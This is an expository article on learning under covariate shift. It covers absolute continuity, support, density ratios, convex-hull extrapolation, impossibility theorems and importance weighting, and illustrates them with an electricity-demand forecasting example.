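# Absolute continuity, support and extrapolation: what a learned function needs in order to predict on unseen test distributions

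## Training and test distributions, support and absolute continuity

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives a list of inputs, each paired with a label, and returns a function (a predictor) that gives a label for any input, including inputs not on the list. An electricity company, for example, may use ten years of daily temperatures and demand to forecast demand from tomorrow's temperature. The standard theory assumes that new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. In practice they often come from a different one, for instance when the climate warms or when the company uses a model built in one city to forecast demand in another. How far anyone can trust the predictor then depends on how the new distribution relates to the old one, and on what they knew beforehand about the relation between input and label.

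Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution of the test inputs. (Many authors use the letters the other way round.) A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures the error of predicting f(x) when the label is y; the squared loss is (f(x) − y)². The expected error of f under P is its average loss over inputs from P, written R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)], and R_Q(f) is the same average over inputs from Q. Training can reduce R_P because the average loss on the training examples is close to it when there are enough examples, but the user cares about R_Q. For the squared loss, let the true function f₀(x) be the mean label at input x. Then R_Q(f) = R_Q(f₀) + E_Q[(f(x) − f₀(x))²]. The first term is noise that no predictor can remove, so reducing R_Q(f) means reducing the second term, the average squared gap between f and f₀ over Q.

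A prior restriction on f₀ usually takes the form of a function class, such as all straight lines or all continuous functions. The class is the set that f₀ is assumed to belong to, or the set from which the learner chooses. A worst-case guarantee bounds the error under Q for every f₀ in the class, including the least favourable one, which makes it much stronger than a good score on one test set.

Everything that follows assumes covariate shift unless a passage explicitly drops that assumption. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, define it as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of the label given the input unchanged. A change in the labelling rule is a separate problem. For example, if households buy air conditioners, electricity demand at 25 °C rises, and the old records at 25 °C become misleading however many there are,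 even if the training and test inputs have the same distribution.

Whether a shift is a covariate shift can depend on which features count as the input. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example on a square where x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1. Training inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and test inputs fill the other two. The label is 1 in the upper quarter and 0 in the lower quarter of each set. With both coordinates as input, the rule "label 1 if x₂ is positive" holds in training and test. If a model keeps only x₁, the relationship between input and label reverses, since negative x₁ goes with label 1 in training and label 0 in the test.

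### Support, absolute continuity and the density ratio

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set with probability one. When inputs are vectors of real numbers, this is equivalent to saying that a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. If training temperatures are uniform between 0 and 30 °C, the support is the interval [0, 30].

Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, or P dominates Q, if every set with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. At the opposite extreme, P and Q are singular if they put all their probability on disjoint sets.

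When P dominates Q, there is a function w = dQ/dP, the density ratio, which gives how much more likely an input is in the test than in training. If both distributions have densities p and q, then w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The ratio converts averages under one distribution into averages under the other:

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)].

In general the ratio would involve inputs and labels jointly, but under covariate shift the distribution of the label given the input is the same in training and test, so that factor cancels. A learner who knows w can therefore estimate the test error using only training labels, by weighting each training example by w(x). Estimating w requires test inputs but not test labels, so Feng and Tian count labelled training data plus unlabelled test inputs as sufficient "in many cases", and training data alone as insufficient in general. They call an infinite ratio, which arises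 where Q has density and P has none, "not fixable in general". Domination rules out that case, but it does not determine how large w can grow or how much a large w harms the estimate.

If P dominates Q, then the support of Q lies inside the support of P, but the converse can fail. To prove the implication, note that the complement of the support of P has probability zero under P, and therefore under Q. The support of P is then a closed set with probability one under Q, so it contains the support of Q.

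The converse is false, since the support of Q can lie inside the support of P even when P does not dominate Q. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let Q be a point mass at 0.5. The support of Q is {0.5}, which lies inside the support of P. But {0.5} has probability zero under P and probability one under Q, so P does not dominate Q, and the two are mutually singular. A predictor that equals f₀ everywhere except at 0.5 has no excess error under P, but its excess error under Q can be arbitrarily large. More training data will not help, because a sample of any size from P contains 0.5 with probability zero.

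This may look like a technicality, and sometimes it is. If f and f₀ are both continuous and differ at 0.5, they differ on a small interval around it, and P gives that interval positive probability. For continuous functions, then, inclusion of supports is enough to rule out such a disagreement, though that already uses an assumption about the functions. The distinction also vanishes when inputs take finitely many values, as digital images strictly speaking do: there, each point of the support has positive probability of its own. (With so many possible images this is little comfort to someone who has a million of them.)

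Similar cases arise in less artificial settings, wherever test inputs lie on a thinner set than training inputs. Wu and colleagues give one with the same square and training distribution, but with test inputs only on the vertical segment x₁ = 0. The segment runs along the edges of the two training quarters, so it belongs to the support of P, but its area is zero, so P gives it no weight. If the coordinate x₁ is dropped, the two distributions coincide, because x₂ is uniform on [−1, 1] in both training and test. A domain-adversarial neural network, which is trained to make its internal representations of training and test inputs look alike, will use x₂ here and classify every test input correctly. When the test inputs lie in the two empty quarters instead, either coordinate makes the distributions match, so the same method has no basis for choosing x₂ over x₁. Its success on the segment is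 therefore partly luck, since the label happens to depend only on x₂, the coordinate whose distribution is the same in training and test.

### Splitting the test distribution

Most realistic shifts fall between domination and singularity. The Lebesgue decomposition theorem covers all of them: for any P and Q there is exactly one way to write

Q = Q_a + Q_s,

where P dominates Q_a, and Q_s and P are singular. Each part is a measure with total mass at most one, and the two masses add up to one. Suppose training temperatures are uniform on 0–30 °C and test temperatures are uniform on 15–45 °C. Then Q_a is the half of Q on 15–30 °C, with density ratio 1 there and 0 below 15 °C, and Q_s is the half above 30 °C.

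Wu and colleagues, who apply the theorem to the internal representations of a network, read the two parts as what training can and cannot observe of the test distribution. The test error splits in the same way:

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] + (the loss of f integrated over Q_s),

where w is now the density ratio of Q_a. Training data bear on the first term. On the second they have no bearing at all unless something connects the values of f₀ on one set to its values on another. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the second term can be anything from zero up to the mass of Q_s, so a forecaster with a perfect record below 30 °C may still be wrong on half of the new days. If the loss has no ceiling, as with squared error, neither does the second term.

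The split also matters for measuring shift. Wu and colleagues object to methods that penalise a single distance between the training and test distributions, because that distance combines the absolutely continuous and singular parts. It can be large even when Q_s is zero, just because some inputs are more common in the test than in training. Changing a network's representation to reduce the distance may then harm its performance unnecessarily.

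On the singular part, the covariate shift assumption places almost no constraint on the labels. Training and test inputs never coincide there, so any labelling rule for the training set can be combined with any rule for the test set into a single rule that holds for both. The assumption constrains the labels only where P and Q overlap. Predicting demand at 40 °C therefore requires a separate assumption about how it relates to demand at 25 °C.

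### The convex hull of the training sample

Machine-learning papers also use "extrapolation" in a geometric sense that has little to do with support. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set containing them; in the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a model interpolates at a new input if the input lies in the convex hull of the training sample, and extrapolates otherwise. They argue that interpolation in this sense almost never happens above about 100 dimensions, even when P and Q are equal. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) contains the same observation and gives the reason that most of a high-dimensional body's volume lies near its boundary.

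The claim is easy to verify when P is uniform on the unit ball in d dimensions. Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020), in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, show that a new point from P lies in the hull of n earlier ones with probability at most n/2^d. If the new point z lies in the hull, it is a weighted average of training points, so the inner product of z with itself is the same weighted average of their inner products with z. At least one training point must therefore have an inner product with z at least as large as the inner product of z with itself. This happens exactly when z lies in the ball whose diameter is the segment from the origin to that training point. Each such ball has radius at most 1/2 and fills at most 1/2^d of the unit ball, so n of them fill at most n/2^d. For d = 100 and a million training points, the probability is below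 10⁻²⁴. Each training point is also very likely to lie outside the hull of the others. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, calculate that among 2.7 million points drawn uniformly from the 100-dimensional ball, with probability above 0.99 every point is a vertex of the hull of the whole set.

Balestriero and colleagues (2021) quote a theorem that a new point from the ball falls inside the hull with probability approaching one as soon as n exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. That cannot be right, because just above this threshold the upper bound on that probability, n/2^d, is still close to zero. (Sample sizes of that order seem to belong to the other event, that all n points are vertices.) *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) collects the known thresholds at which the hull starts to fill the body. For the cube it is about 2.14^d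 points. For the ball it is about e^((d/2) log d), which at d = 100 comes to 10¹⁰⁰, so the correction strengthens the 2021 paper's conclusion. *Half-space depth of log-concave probability measures* (Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2022) shows that for all log-concave distributions, including Gaussians, the hull captures a vanishing share of the probability unless the sample is exponentially large in d, or nearly so.

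Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues passed photographs from the ImageNet collection through a trained network that turns each into 512 numbers, and kept a random selection of those numbers. When they kept 10 numbers, 90% of test images fell inside the convex hull of about a million training images. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that this result depends on the coordinates. He found that the 128-number final hidden layer of small image classifiers could be compressed to 4 or 8 numbers without losing accuracy, and that the great majority of test images lay in the training hull in that compressed space. He also found that closeness to training examples tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. These findings suggest that hull membership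 is the wrong criterion, though they do not refute the geometric result.

Whether test inputs lie in the convex hull of the training sample also does not determine whether P dominates Q. When P and Q are equal, P dominates Q with density ratio 1 and ordinary learning theory applies, even when nearly every new input lies outside the hull. If P is uniform on the two intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], the point 1.5 lies inside the hull of any sample that includes points from both intervals, although P assigns zero probability to the region around it. A nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point into or out of the hull, but a one-to-one change of coordinates that is measurable in both directions does not affect domination. The hull also depends on the particular finite sample, while support and domination depend only on the distributions.

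From here on, extrapolation means prediction at inputs outside the support of P, as it does in Shen and Meinshausen's *Engression* (2023). In their example, a small neural network trained on data from a cubic function, with inputs between −2 and 2, matched the function almost perfectly on that interval and behaved arbitrarily outside it. They note that a linear function, by contrast, is generally determined everywhere by its values on the support. Feng and Tian show that if the true function is linear and the training inputs vary enough in every direction, least squares on n training examples recovers the coefficients with an error of order 1/√n. The excess squared error under Q is then of order 1/n, without reweighting or domination, as long as the test inputs are not too large.

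A guarantee on Q can therefore start from either of two assumptions. The first is that P dominates Q, meaning that every set of inputs with positive probability in the test distribution also has positive probability in training. The second, the identification condition, is that the function belongs to a class in which any two members that agree with probability one under P also agree with probability one under Q. The function's values on training inputs then determine its values on test inputs.

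## Why training labels alone do not fix predictions elsewhere

An electricity company with unlimited records of demand on days between 0 and 30 °C can't determine demand at 40 °C from those records alone. One possible demand curve keeps rising above 30 °C as people turn up their air conditioning. Another is identical up to 30 °C but flat above it, because every unit is already running at full power. Both curves would produce the same records, so any forecast for 40 °C is wrong for at least one of them.

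### The two-function argument

The general version has three premises.

1. The learner sees labels only at inputs drawn from P.
2. The class of functions that might be true contains two, f and g, that agree with probability one under P and differ on a set D with Q(D) > 0.
3. Where f and g agree, the labels have the same distribution whichever of them is true.

A training sample of any size therefore has the same distribution under f as under g. So does the learner's output h, even if the learner uses random numbers, has unlimited computing power and is given P, Q and the class exactly. At each input in D, h can match f or g but not both. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the loss counts mistakes, the errors of h when f is true and when g is true add up to at least Q(D), so one of them is at least Q(D)/2. For squared loss, (h − f)² + (h − g)² is at least (f − g)²/2, so the larger of the two average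 errors is at least E_Q[(f − g)²]/4. A learner told that only f and g are possible can attain this bound by predicting halfway between them.

The possible error therefore depends on how far apart two functions that agree on the support can be elsewhere. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), which treats test distributions as the result of interventions on a system, shows that this distance has no limit for the class of all continuous functions. If the test inputs reach an open region outside the support of P, then for any predictor and any number c there is a model with the same training distribution under which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible by at least c. If instead no function in the class has a gradient larger than K and no test input lies further than δ from the support, two functions that agree on the support can differ by at most 2Kδ,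 which caps the squared error at 4K²δ². Premise 2 still holds for this class, so more data will not bring the worst-case error to zero.

To avoid this conclusion, one must either collect labels elsewhere, which changes premise 1, or assume something about the function that rules out every pair of functions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, which denies premise 2. Without such an assumption, there are many of these pairs. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that, for time series and similar data, infinitely many processes agree on any finite training window, to within any fixed tolerance, and differ arbitrarily outside it.

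### The identification condition for different classes

The identification condition negates premise 2 by requiring that functions in the class that agree under P also agree under Q. If it fails, the two-function argument applies. Otherwise, unlimited training data determine the true function at all test inputs, except on a set with probability zero under Q.

For a learner who assumes only that the function is measurable, the identification condition holds exactly when P dominates Q (that is, when Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). If P dominates Q and two functions f and g agree with probability one under P, the set where they differ has probability zero under P and therefore under Q. If P does not dominate Q, some set A has probability zero under P but positive probability under Q. The function that is 0 everywhere and the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere then agree with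 probability one under P but not under Q. Both functions take only the values 0 and 1, so the condition is also equivalent to domination for the class of all two-label classifiers.

Smaller classes contain fewer pairs that could break the condition, so they demand less of P and Q.

| Function class | What the identification condition requires | A pair that breaks it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| All measurable functions | P dominates Q | 0, and the function that is 1 on a set that only Q gives weight |
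| Continuous functions | Q gives probability one to the support of P | 0, and the distance from x to the support of P |
| Analytic functions on an open interval | The support of P has an accumulation point in the interval* | 0 and sin(πx), when the support of P consists of whole numbers |
| Polynomials in one variable | The support of P has infinitely many points* | 0 and (x − x₁)⋯(x − xₙ), when the support of P is x₁, …, xₙ |
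| Linear functions a·x of several variables | The support of P spans every direction that Q uses | 0 and a·x, with a perpendicular to all training inputs but not to all test inputs |

*Or else Q gives probability one to the support of P, as for continuous functions.

The row for continuous functions generalises the earlier example of a point mass at 0.5, because continuous functions that agree with probability one under P agree on its whole support. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, and its zeros are isolated unless it is zero everywhere. Two analytic functions are therefore identical if they agree on a set with an accumulation point (a point with others of the set arbitrarily close to it). A nonzero polynomial of degree k has at most k zeros, so two polynomials that agree on an infinite support are identical. If the learner knows that the degree is at most k,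 k + 1 points are enough to determine the polynomial.

Training labels do not determine a linear function when two of its inputs always move together in training. Suppose two thermometers stand side by side for ten years and always give the same reading. The functions x₁ and x₂ then agree on every training input, so the labels do not determine how a regression should divide the weight between them. If someone later moves one thermometer indoors, the regression's predictions will depend on how the weight was divided.

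*A causal framework for distribution generalization* makes a slightly stronger assumption, that any two functions in the class that are equal on the support of the training inputs are equal everywhere. Besides combinations of fixed functions, its examples include smooth functions that continue in a straight line outside the support. These smooth functions can take any differentiable shape on the support, and their class satisfies the assumption only because it specifies how they continue outside it.

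All this concerns identification with unlimited data, and identification does not guarantee accurate predictions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, recall that continuing an analytic function of one variable beyond the interval of the data has an infinite condition number, so there is no limit to how much it can magnify errors in the data. For instance, one polynomial of degree 20 stays within a billionth of zero on [−1, 1] but reaches about 137 at x = 2. A learner can distinguish it from zero with exact data, but not with measurement error of one part in a million.

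### Three functions are enough

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that premise 2 can hold even for a very small class. It assumes a countably infinite set of inputs, labels of 0 or 1 without noise, and a class of at least three functions that contains the true one. At every input, at least two of any three functions give the same label, because there are only two labels. Three functions form only three pairs, so at least one pair must agree on infinitely many inputs.

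Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 upward, and the class contains just three rules. The first gives label 1 to every number, the second only to even numbers, and the third only to multiples of four. The second and third rules both give label 0 to every odd number, so a learner that has seen only odd numbers cannot choose between them, even after a million labelled examples.

Their no-free-lunch theorem follows directly. For any such class and any number M, there is a set of M training inputs such that no learner can recover every function in the class, even when given every label on that set. The set depends on the class but not on the learner, so a better learner does not help.

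This argument needs more than two functions and a finite set of labels. Two functions are not enough because they may disagree everywhere, as "even" and "odd" do, and then a single label separates them. Yang and colleagues note that their results extend to any finite label set. With k labels, the same counting argument needs k + 1 functions. The argument fails for real-valued labels. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so the labels at any two different training inputs identify the line, even if an adversary picks the inputs.

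For two-label problems, the failure comes mostly from letting an adversary choose the training inputs. If inputs become available in an order that is fixed in advance and eventually includes all of them, then for any finite class there is a point after which the labels identify the true function. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee applies to a class together with a particular way of dividing inputs into training and test, so a guarantee for training on short sequences and testing on longer ones does not automatically carry over to another division. Guarantees still depend on the choice of training inputs when a small error is allowed. If Q gives positive probability to every input, there is a fixed error level ε such that, for each M, some set of M training inputs leaves every learner with an error above ε for some function in the class.

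Two further theorems replace the adversary's list with random samples from P. In the favourable one, the class is finite and P gives positive probability to every input. One sample size then works for every function in the class, whatever Q is. Any two functions differ on a set with positive probability under P, and α is the smallest of these probabilities. With K functions, the chance that n examples miss at least one of these sets is at most K(K − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With three functions and α equal to one in a million, about 4.8 million examples bring this bound below 5%. This is a case of domination because a distribution that gives positive probability to every input in a countable set dominates every other distribution on that set.

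In the unfavourable case, Q gives positive probability to every input, and the class again has at least three functions but may be infinite. Then there is a training distribution P with infinite support, and an ε > 0, such that for every learner and every sample size, some function in the class leaves the learner with an error above ε with probability at least one half. One can construct P by choosing two functions in the class that agree on infinitely many inputs and spreading all the training probability over those inputs. The bound then follows from the two-function argument. The theorem shows only that some such P exists. A training distribution can miss many inputs without harm if every two functions in the class differ somewhere on its support.

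### When the labelling rule stays the same

Covariate shift guarantees the same labelling rule in training and test, so a common reply is that assuming it is enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) tests this claim for learners that receive labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs. In its simplest example, the inputs are points in the interval [0, 1], spaced ξ apart. The training inputs are the odd multiples of ξ, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the even multiples, all labelled 1. The paper's figure shows the case ξ = 2/23, which has six points of each kind.

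The training and test sets share no inputs, so the covariate shift assumption holds trivially. The learner chooses among threshold functions, which label inputs below some value t as 1 and all others as 0. One threshold function labels every training point correctly, and another labels every test point correctly. But any threshold function that labels every training point correctly has t no larger than ξ and mislabels at least five of the six test points.

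The distributions also look alike. Training and test points alternate, so no interval contains more than one extra point of either kind, and its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most 1/6. As ξ shrinks, that difference goes to zero while the test error approaches one. (The paper gives the distance between the distributions as ξ and the error as at least 1 − ξ. Counting the points gives roughly 4ξ, since its distance includes a factor of two, and 1 − 2ξ. The argument is unaffected.)

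Many authors strengthen covariate shift by also requiring that P dominate Q. Ben-David and colleagues omit this requirement for clarity, and remark that giving every missing point a very small weight would restore it without changing what their examples demonstrate. Domination does not guarantee that any particular sample size is enough. Suppose the test points each have positive probability under P, but only one in a billion in total. Then P dominates Q, and unlimited data would reveal their labels, but a training sample of a million will contain none of them about 999 times in 1,000.

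### When the distributions are close

The alternating points also show that training labels can be insufficient even when the test distribution is close to the training distribution. Ben-David and colleagues prove a general version of this for all learners and for every class of finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in all possible ways) over an infinite set of inputs. For any ε, there are training and test distributions at distance at most ε such that every learner faces some labelling rule that satisfies covariate shift and gives it a test error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds for labelled and unlabelled samples of any size. In the proof, two possible rules agree with the training labels, but one gives label 1 to all test points and the other gives them 0, so the learner's test errors under the two rules add up to one.

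The distance in this theorem compares the probabilities that P and Q give to sets on which two functions in the class disagree, which for thresholds are intervals. When it is small, two thresholds that agree under P nearly agree under Q, so the class satisfies an approximate form of the identification condition. Learning still fails on the alternating points because the true rule is far from every threshold. In the six-point case, the training and test errors of the best single threshold add up to 5/6. A small distance does help if the class also contains one function with low error on both distributions. Earlier work that Ben-David and colleagues cite shows that the training and test errors of any function in the class then differ by at most the distance plus the low-error function's combined error on the two distributions.

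A bound based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set, needs no restriction on the function. If the distance is τ, functions that agree with probability one under P differ with probability at most τ under Q. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound of this type, which adds twice the total variation distance to the sampling error and the difference between the two labelling rules. Only the sampling error shrinks with more data. The distance is 1/2 for training temperatures uniform on 0–30 °C and test temperatures uniform on 15–45 °C. For mutually singular distributions it is 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

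Wasserstein distances take account of how far apart the inputs are. W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. *Learning where to learn* (2025) proves that for two functions f and g with Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g,

E_Q|f − g| ≤ E_P|f − g| + (L_f + L_g) W₁(P, Q).

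The gap between the true function f and the predictor g grows by at most L_f + L_g for each unit of distance between a training input and a test input. Perfect training removes the first term on the right of the bound, the training error, but leaves the second, (L_f + L_g)W₁, unchanged. In the temperature example, W₁ is 15 °C. If true and predicted demand each change by at most 100 MW per degree, the bound still allows an average error of 3,000 MW, no matter how many records the company has.

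Part of that fixed error comes from not knowing demand above 30 °C. Suppose the company knows demand exactly up to 30 °C and only the slope limit above it. Demand could then rise or fall by 100 MW per degree above 30 °C. These two possible curves differ by 750 MW on average over the test days, so no forecast can guarantee an average error below 375 MW. A forecast that stays flat above 30 °C guarantees 375 MW. The other 2,625 MW arise because W₁ also counts the distance probability moves between temperatures where the company has plenty of records. If the test temperatures were uniform on 0–15 °C, P would dominate Q and exact knowledge under P would mean zero error under Q, yet the bound would still allow 1,500 MW.

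The penalty grows with dimension. Adcock and colleagues consider a cube that expands from side 1 to side 1 + δ, for which the distance between the uniform distributions is of order δ√d. In 10,000 dimensions, a 1% expansion moves the average input by about 0.6. A smaller Lipschitz constant would reduce the penalty, but using one assumes that the true function changes more slowly. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), which derives a similar bound for synthetic training data, notes that lowering the constant makes the function class fit the true function less well, so the total bound may first fall and then rise.

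The alternating points show the same tradeoff. Moving each training point by ξ turns P into Q, so W₁ is only ξ. But the label changes from 0 to 1 over that distance, so any function that fits both sets has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/ξ, and the product of this constant and W₁ is at least 1. A small distance between P and Q helps only if the functions in the class change slowly over it.

Good predictions on a test distribution Q also do not require Q to be close to the training distribution P. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* gives guarantees for test distributions arbitrarily far from P in Wasserstein distance, provided the class satisfies the identification condition. Adcock and colleagues prove that, for a class of very smooth functions, the test error goes to zero as the training sample grows, even when Q is singular with respect to P. In their neural network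 experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on a fluid-flow equation, test error also falls steadily with more training data while the Wasserstein distance stays large.

### When unlabelled test inputs are available

Unlabelled test inputs can't show whether f or g is correct, because they are the same under both functions. They are often cheap to collect, and they show where the predictor will be used, but the two-function argument already assumes that the learner knows Q completely.

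A popular way to use unlabeled test inputs is to reweight the training sample until it resembles them, but Ben-David and colleagues show that this can increase the error. Take training inputs uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and test inputs uniform on [0.9, 1]. Without weights, the best threshold on the training data is t = 0.7, which gives label 0 to every test input. With reweighting, only the training examples above 0.9 count, and since these have label 1, the learner picks a threshold that gives label 1 to every test input. This reduces the test error from 100% to zero if the test labels are 1 but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0, and the learner receives the same data in both cases.

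The second case as described violates covariate shift, because training and test inputs above 0.9 have different labels. The alternating construction fixes this by placing the training inputs above 0.9 at the odd positions on a fine grid and the test inputs at the even ones. Reweighting then treats each training point as representative of its neighbours, which nothing in the data justifies. Ben-David and colleagues derive their other impossibility theorem from this construction. It shows that covariate shift together with a single function that has low error on both distributions does not suffice either. In this example, some threshold has training and test errors that add up to at most 0.2 whichever labels the test inputs have, but which threshold does so depends on those labels.

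This is consistent with the reweighting formula for test error (importance sampling), which requires the training distribution P to dominate the test distribution Q. But *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that in many high-dimensional problems, P typically does not cover Q.

Under strong enough assumptions, unlabelled inputs reduce the number of labels needed. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies cases where the training and test distributions are assumed to be very closely related and a small class contains the true function. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of them can be unlabelled test inputs, and the number of labelled examples drops to what ordinary learning with that class would require. Unlabelled inputs can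 also reveal that the test distribution extends outside the support of P, which is useful to know even when it does not improve the predictions.

### When simple functions are likelier

The remaining reply is that f is preferable because it is simpler, even though f and g fit the data equally well. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each function a probability before any data are seen, and updates it on the data. The updated odds of f against g are the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities that f and g give to the data. That ratio is one because the data are equally probable under both functions, so a learner who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of f is still at 99 to 1 after a billion examples.

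A prior replaces the worst case with an average over functions. If the prior gives f a probability of 99%, a learner who always predicts f is wrong on D, on average, only one time in a hundred. But this average describes the learner's actual prospects only to the extent that the prior matches how true functions arise, and the training labels provide no evidence about whether f's prior probability should have been 99% or 50%. Giving g a prior probability of zero is the same as removing it from the class, and giving it a small probability is a weaker form of the same assumption. A prior is useful only if it favours some functions over others. If the set of inputs is finite and every labelling of it with 0s and 1s is equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, and every prediction on an unseen input is right with probability one half.

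Yang and colleagues have a theorem about a learner that lists the functions of a countable class in any order, for instance from simple to complex, and always chooses the first one that fits the labels so far. If the true function is in the class and every input eventually receives a label, the learner eventually settles on that function for good. It can be right even while infinitely many other functions still fit. For example, if the class contains the function that is 0 everywhere and all functions that are 1 at a single input, a learner that lists the zero function first chooses it from the start whenever it is true, though no finite set of labels rules out all the others. But if only inputs in the support of P receive labels, the learner keeps the first function on its list that fits them, and it is permanently wrong if the true function comes later.

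Which function counts as simpler also depends on the language used to describe them. Suppose the curve that keeps rising is the straight line a + bx, where x is the temperature, and the curve that flattens is a + bu, where u is x or 30, whichever is smaller. Someone who thinks in terms of temperature will call the first simpler. An engineer who thinks in terms of how hard the air conditioners are running, which has a maximum, may find the second just as simple, since it is a straight line in u. Choosing between the two descriptions requires knowledge about the air conditioners that records of days below 30 °C do not contain.

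## Test distributions dominated by the training distribution

An electricity company with records for days between 0 and 30 °C can forecast demand on days between 15 and 30 °C without knowing how heatwaves affect demand. Its records already include such days, so the training distribution P dominates the test distribution Q, and a predictor that is correct with probability one under P is also correct with probability one under Q. But real predictors make mistakes, and domination alone gives little idea of how often they will be wrong on test inputs.

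### How a small error under P carries over to Q

Suppose the labels have no noise and a classifier is wrong exactly on a set A of inputs. Its error is then P(A) under the training distribution P and Q(A) under the test distribution Q. If P dominates Q, then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every set A with P(A) < δ has Q(A) < ε.

To see why, suppose this failed for some ε. Then there would be sets A₁, A₂, … with P(Aₙ) < 2⁻ⁿ and Q(Aₙ) ≥ ε. Let A be the set of inputs that belong to infinitely many of them. For each k, A lies inside the union of Aₖ and all later sets, which has probability below 2^(1−k) under P, so P(A) = 0. These unions shrink to A as k grows, and each has probability at least ε under Q, so Q(A) ≥ ε, which contradicts domination.

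The test error therefore goes to zero as the error under P does. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) describes such relationships with a "weak modulus of transfer", the largest error under Q that a function in a given class can have when its error under P is at most ε. For noise-free classification with the class of all measurable classifiers, P dominates Q exactly when this modulus goes to zero as ε does.

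Nothing in the argument says how fast it goes to zero, and it can be very slow. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and let Q give each interval [0, t] the probability 1/(1 + ln(1/t)). Q has a density, so P dominates it. A classifier that is wrong only on the first millionth of the interval has an error of 6.7% under Q. If it is wrong only on the first trillionth, the error is still 3.5%, and getting below 1% requires an error under P of about 10⁻⁴³. (For squared error even the limit can fail, because f may be very far from f₀ on a very small set. It holds if the gap between them has a ceiling.)

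A bound on the density ratio w = dQ/dP gives a usable rate. If w is at most B everywhere, then

Q(A) = E_P[w(x) 1_A(x)] ≤ B · P(A),

where 1_A is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The same step shows that the average squared gap between f and f₀ is at most B times as large under Q as under P. For training temperatures uniform on 0–30 °C and test temperatures uniform on 15–30 °C, B is 2. Since w averages to 1 under P, B is never below 1.

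Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, observes that under such a bound, any algorithm that can make its error under P arbitrarily small also learns the test task, without seeing any test inputs. He adds that the bound can become meaningless when the error under P can't go below some positive level, which may happen because the labels are noisy or the class is too simple to contain the true function. For example, with an error of 10% and B = 20, the bound allows a test error of 200%. Noise is the lesser problem, because for squared loss one can apply the bound to the gap between f and f₀, which excludes the noise. If the class is too simple, the gap can't be reduced to zero, and the bound multiplies what remains by B.

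Many natural density ratios have no upper bound. An example in Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, has training inputs uniform on [0, 1] and a test density of −ln x, which grows without limit near zero. What often remains finite is the second moment of the ratio, V = E_P[w²], which is 2 in this example. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

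Q(A) ≤ √(V · P(A)).

The square root makes this inequality much weaker than a bound on w. If the error under P is one in 10,000, the inequality guarantees only that the error under Q is at most 1.4%, while w ≤ 2 would guarantee at most 0.02%. In the example, the worst possible test error is about 0.1%, because w grows slowly near zero.

### Weighting the training examples

These inequalities apply to a predictor trained without any regard to Q. A learner who knows w can use it in training, through the reweighting formula for the test error. If P and Q have densities p and q, and L_f(x) is the expected loss of f at input x, the formula follows in one line:

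R_Q(f) = ∫ L_f(x) q(x) dx = ∫ L_f(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx = E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)].

Domination makes the division by p(x) harmless, since Q then gives no weight to inputs where p is zero. Replacing the last average by one over n training examples gives the weighted training error

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For any fixed f, this estimate equals R_Q(f) on average over samples. Importance weighting means choosing the f that minimises the estimate. In *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, Hou and Xia (2026) trace the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

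An estimate that is right on average can still be inaccurate. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted training error is at most V/n, so as a rule of thumb n weighted training examples give about as accurate an estimate as n/V labelled test examples. A cruder method shows why the effective sample size shrinks. If w is at most B, a learner can keep each training example with probability w(x)/B and discard the rest. The remaining examples are a sample from Q, but the learner needs B training examples on average to obtain each one.

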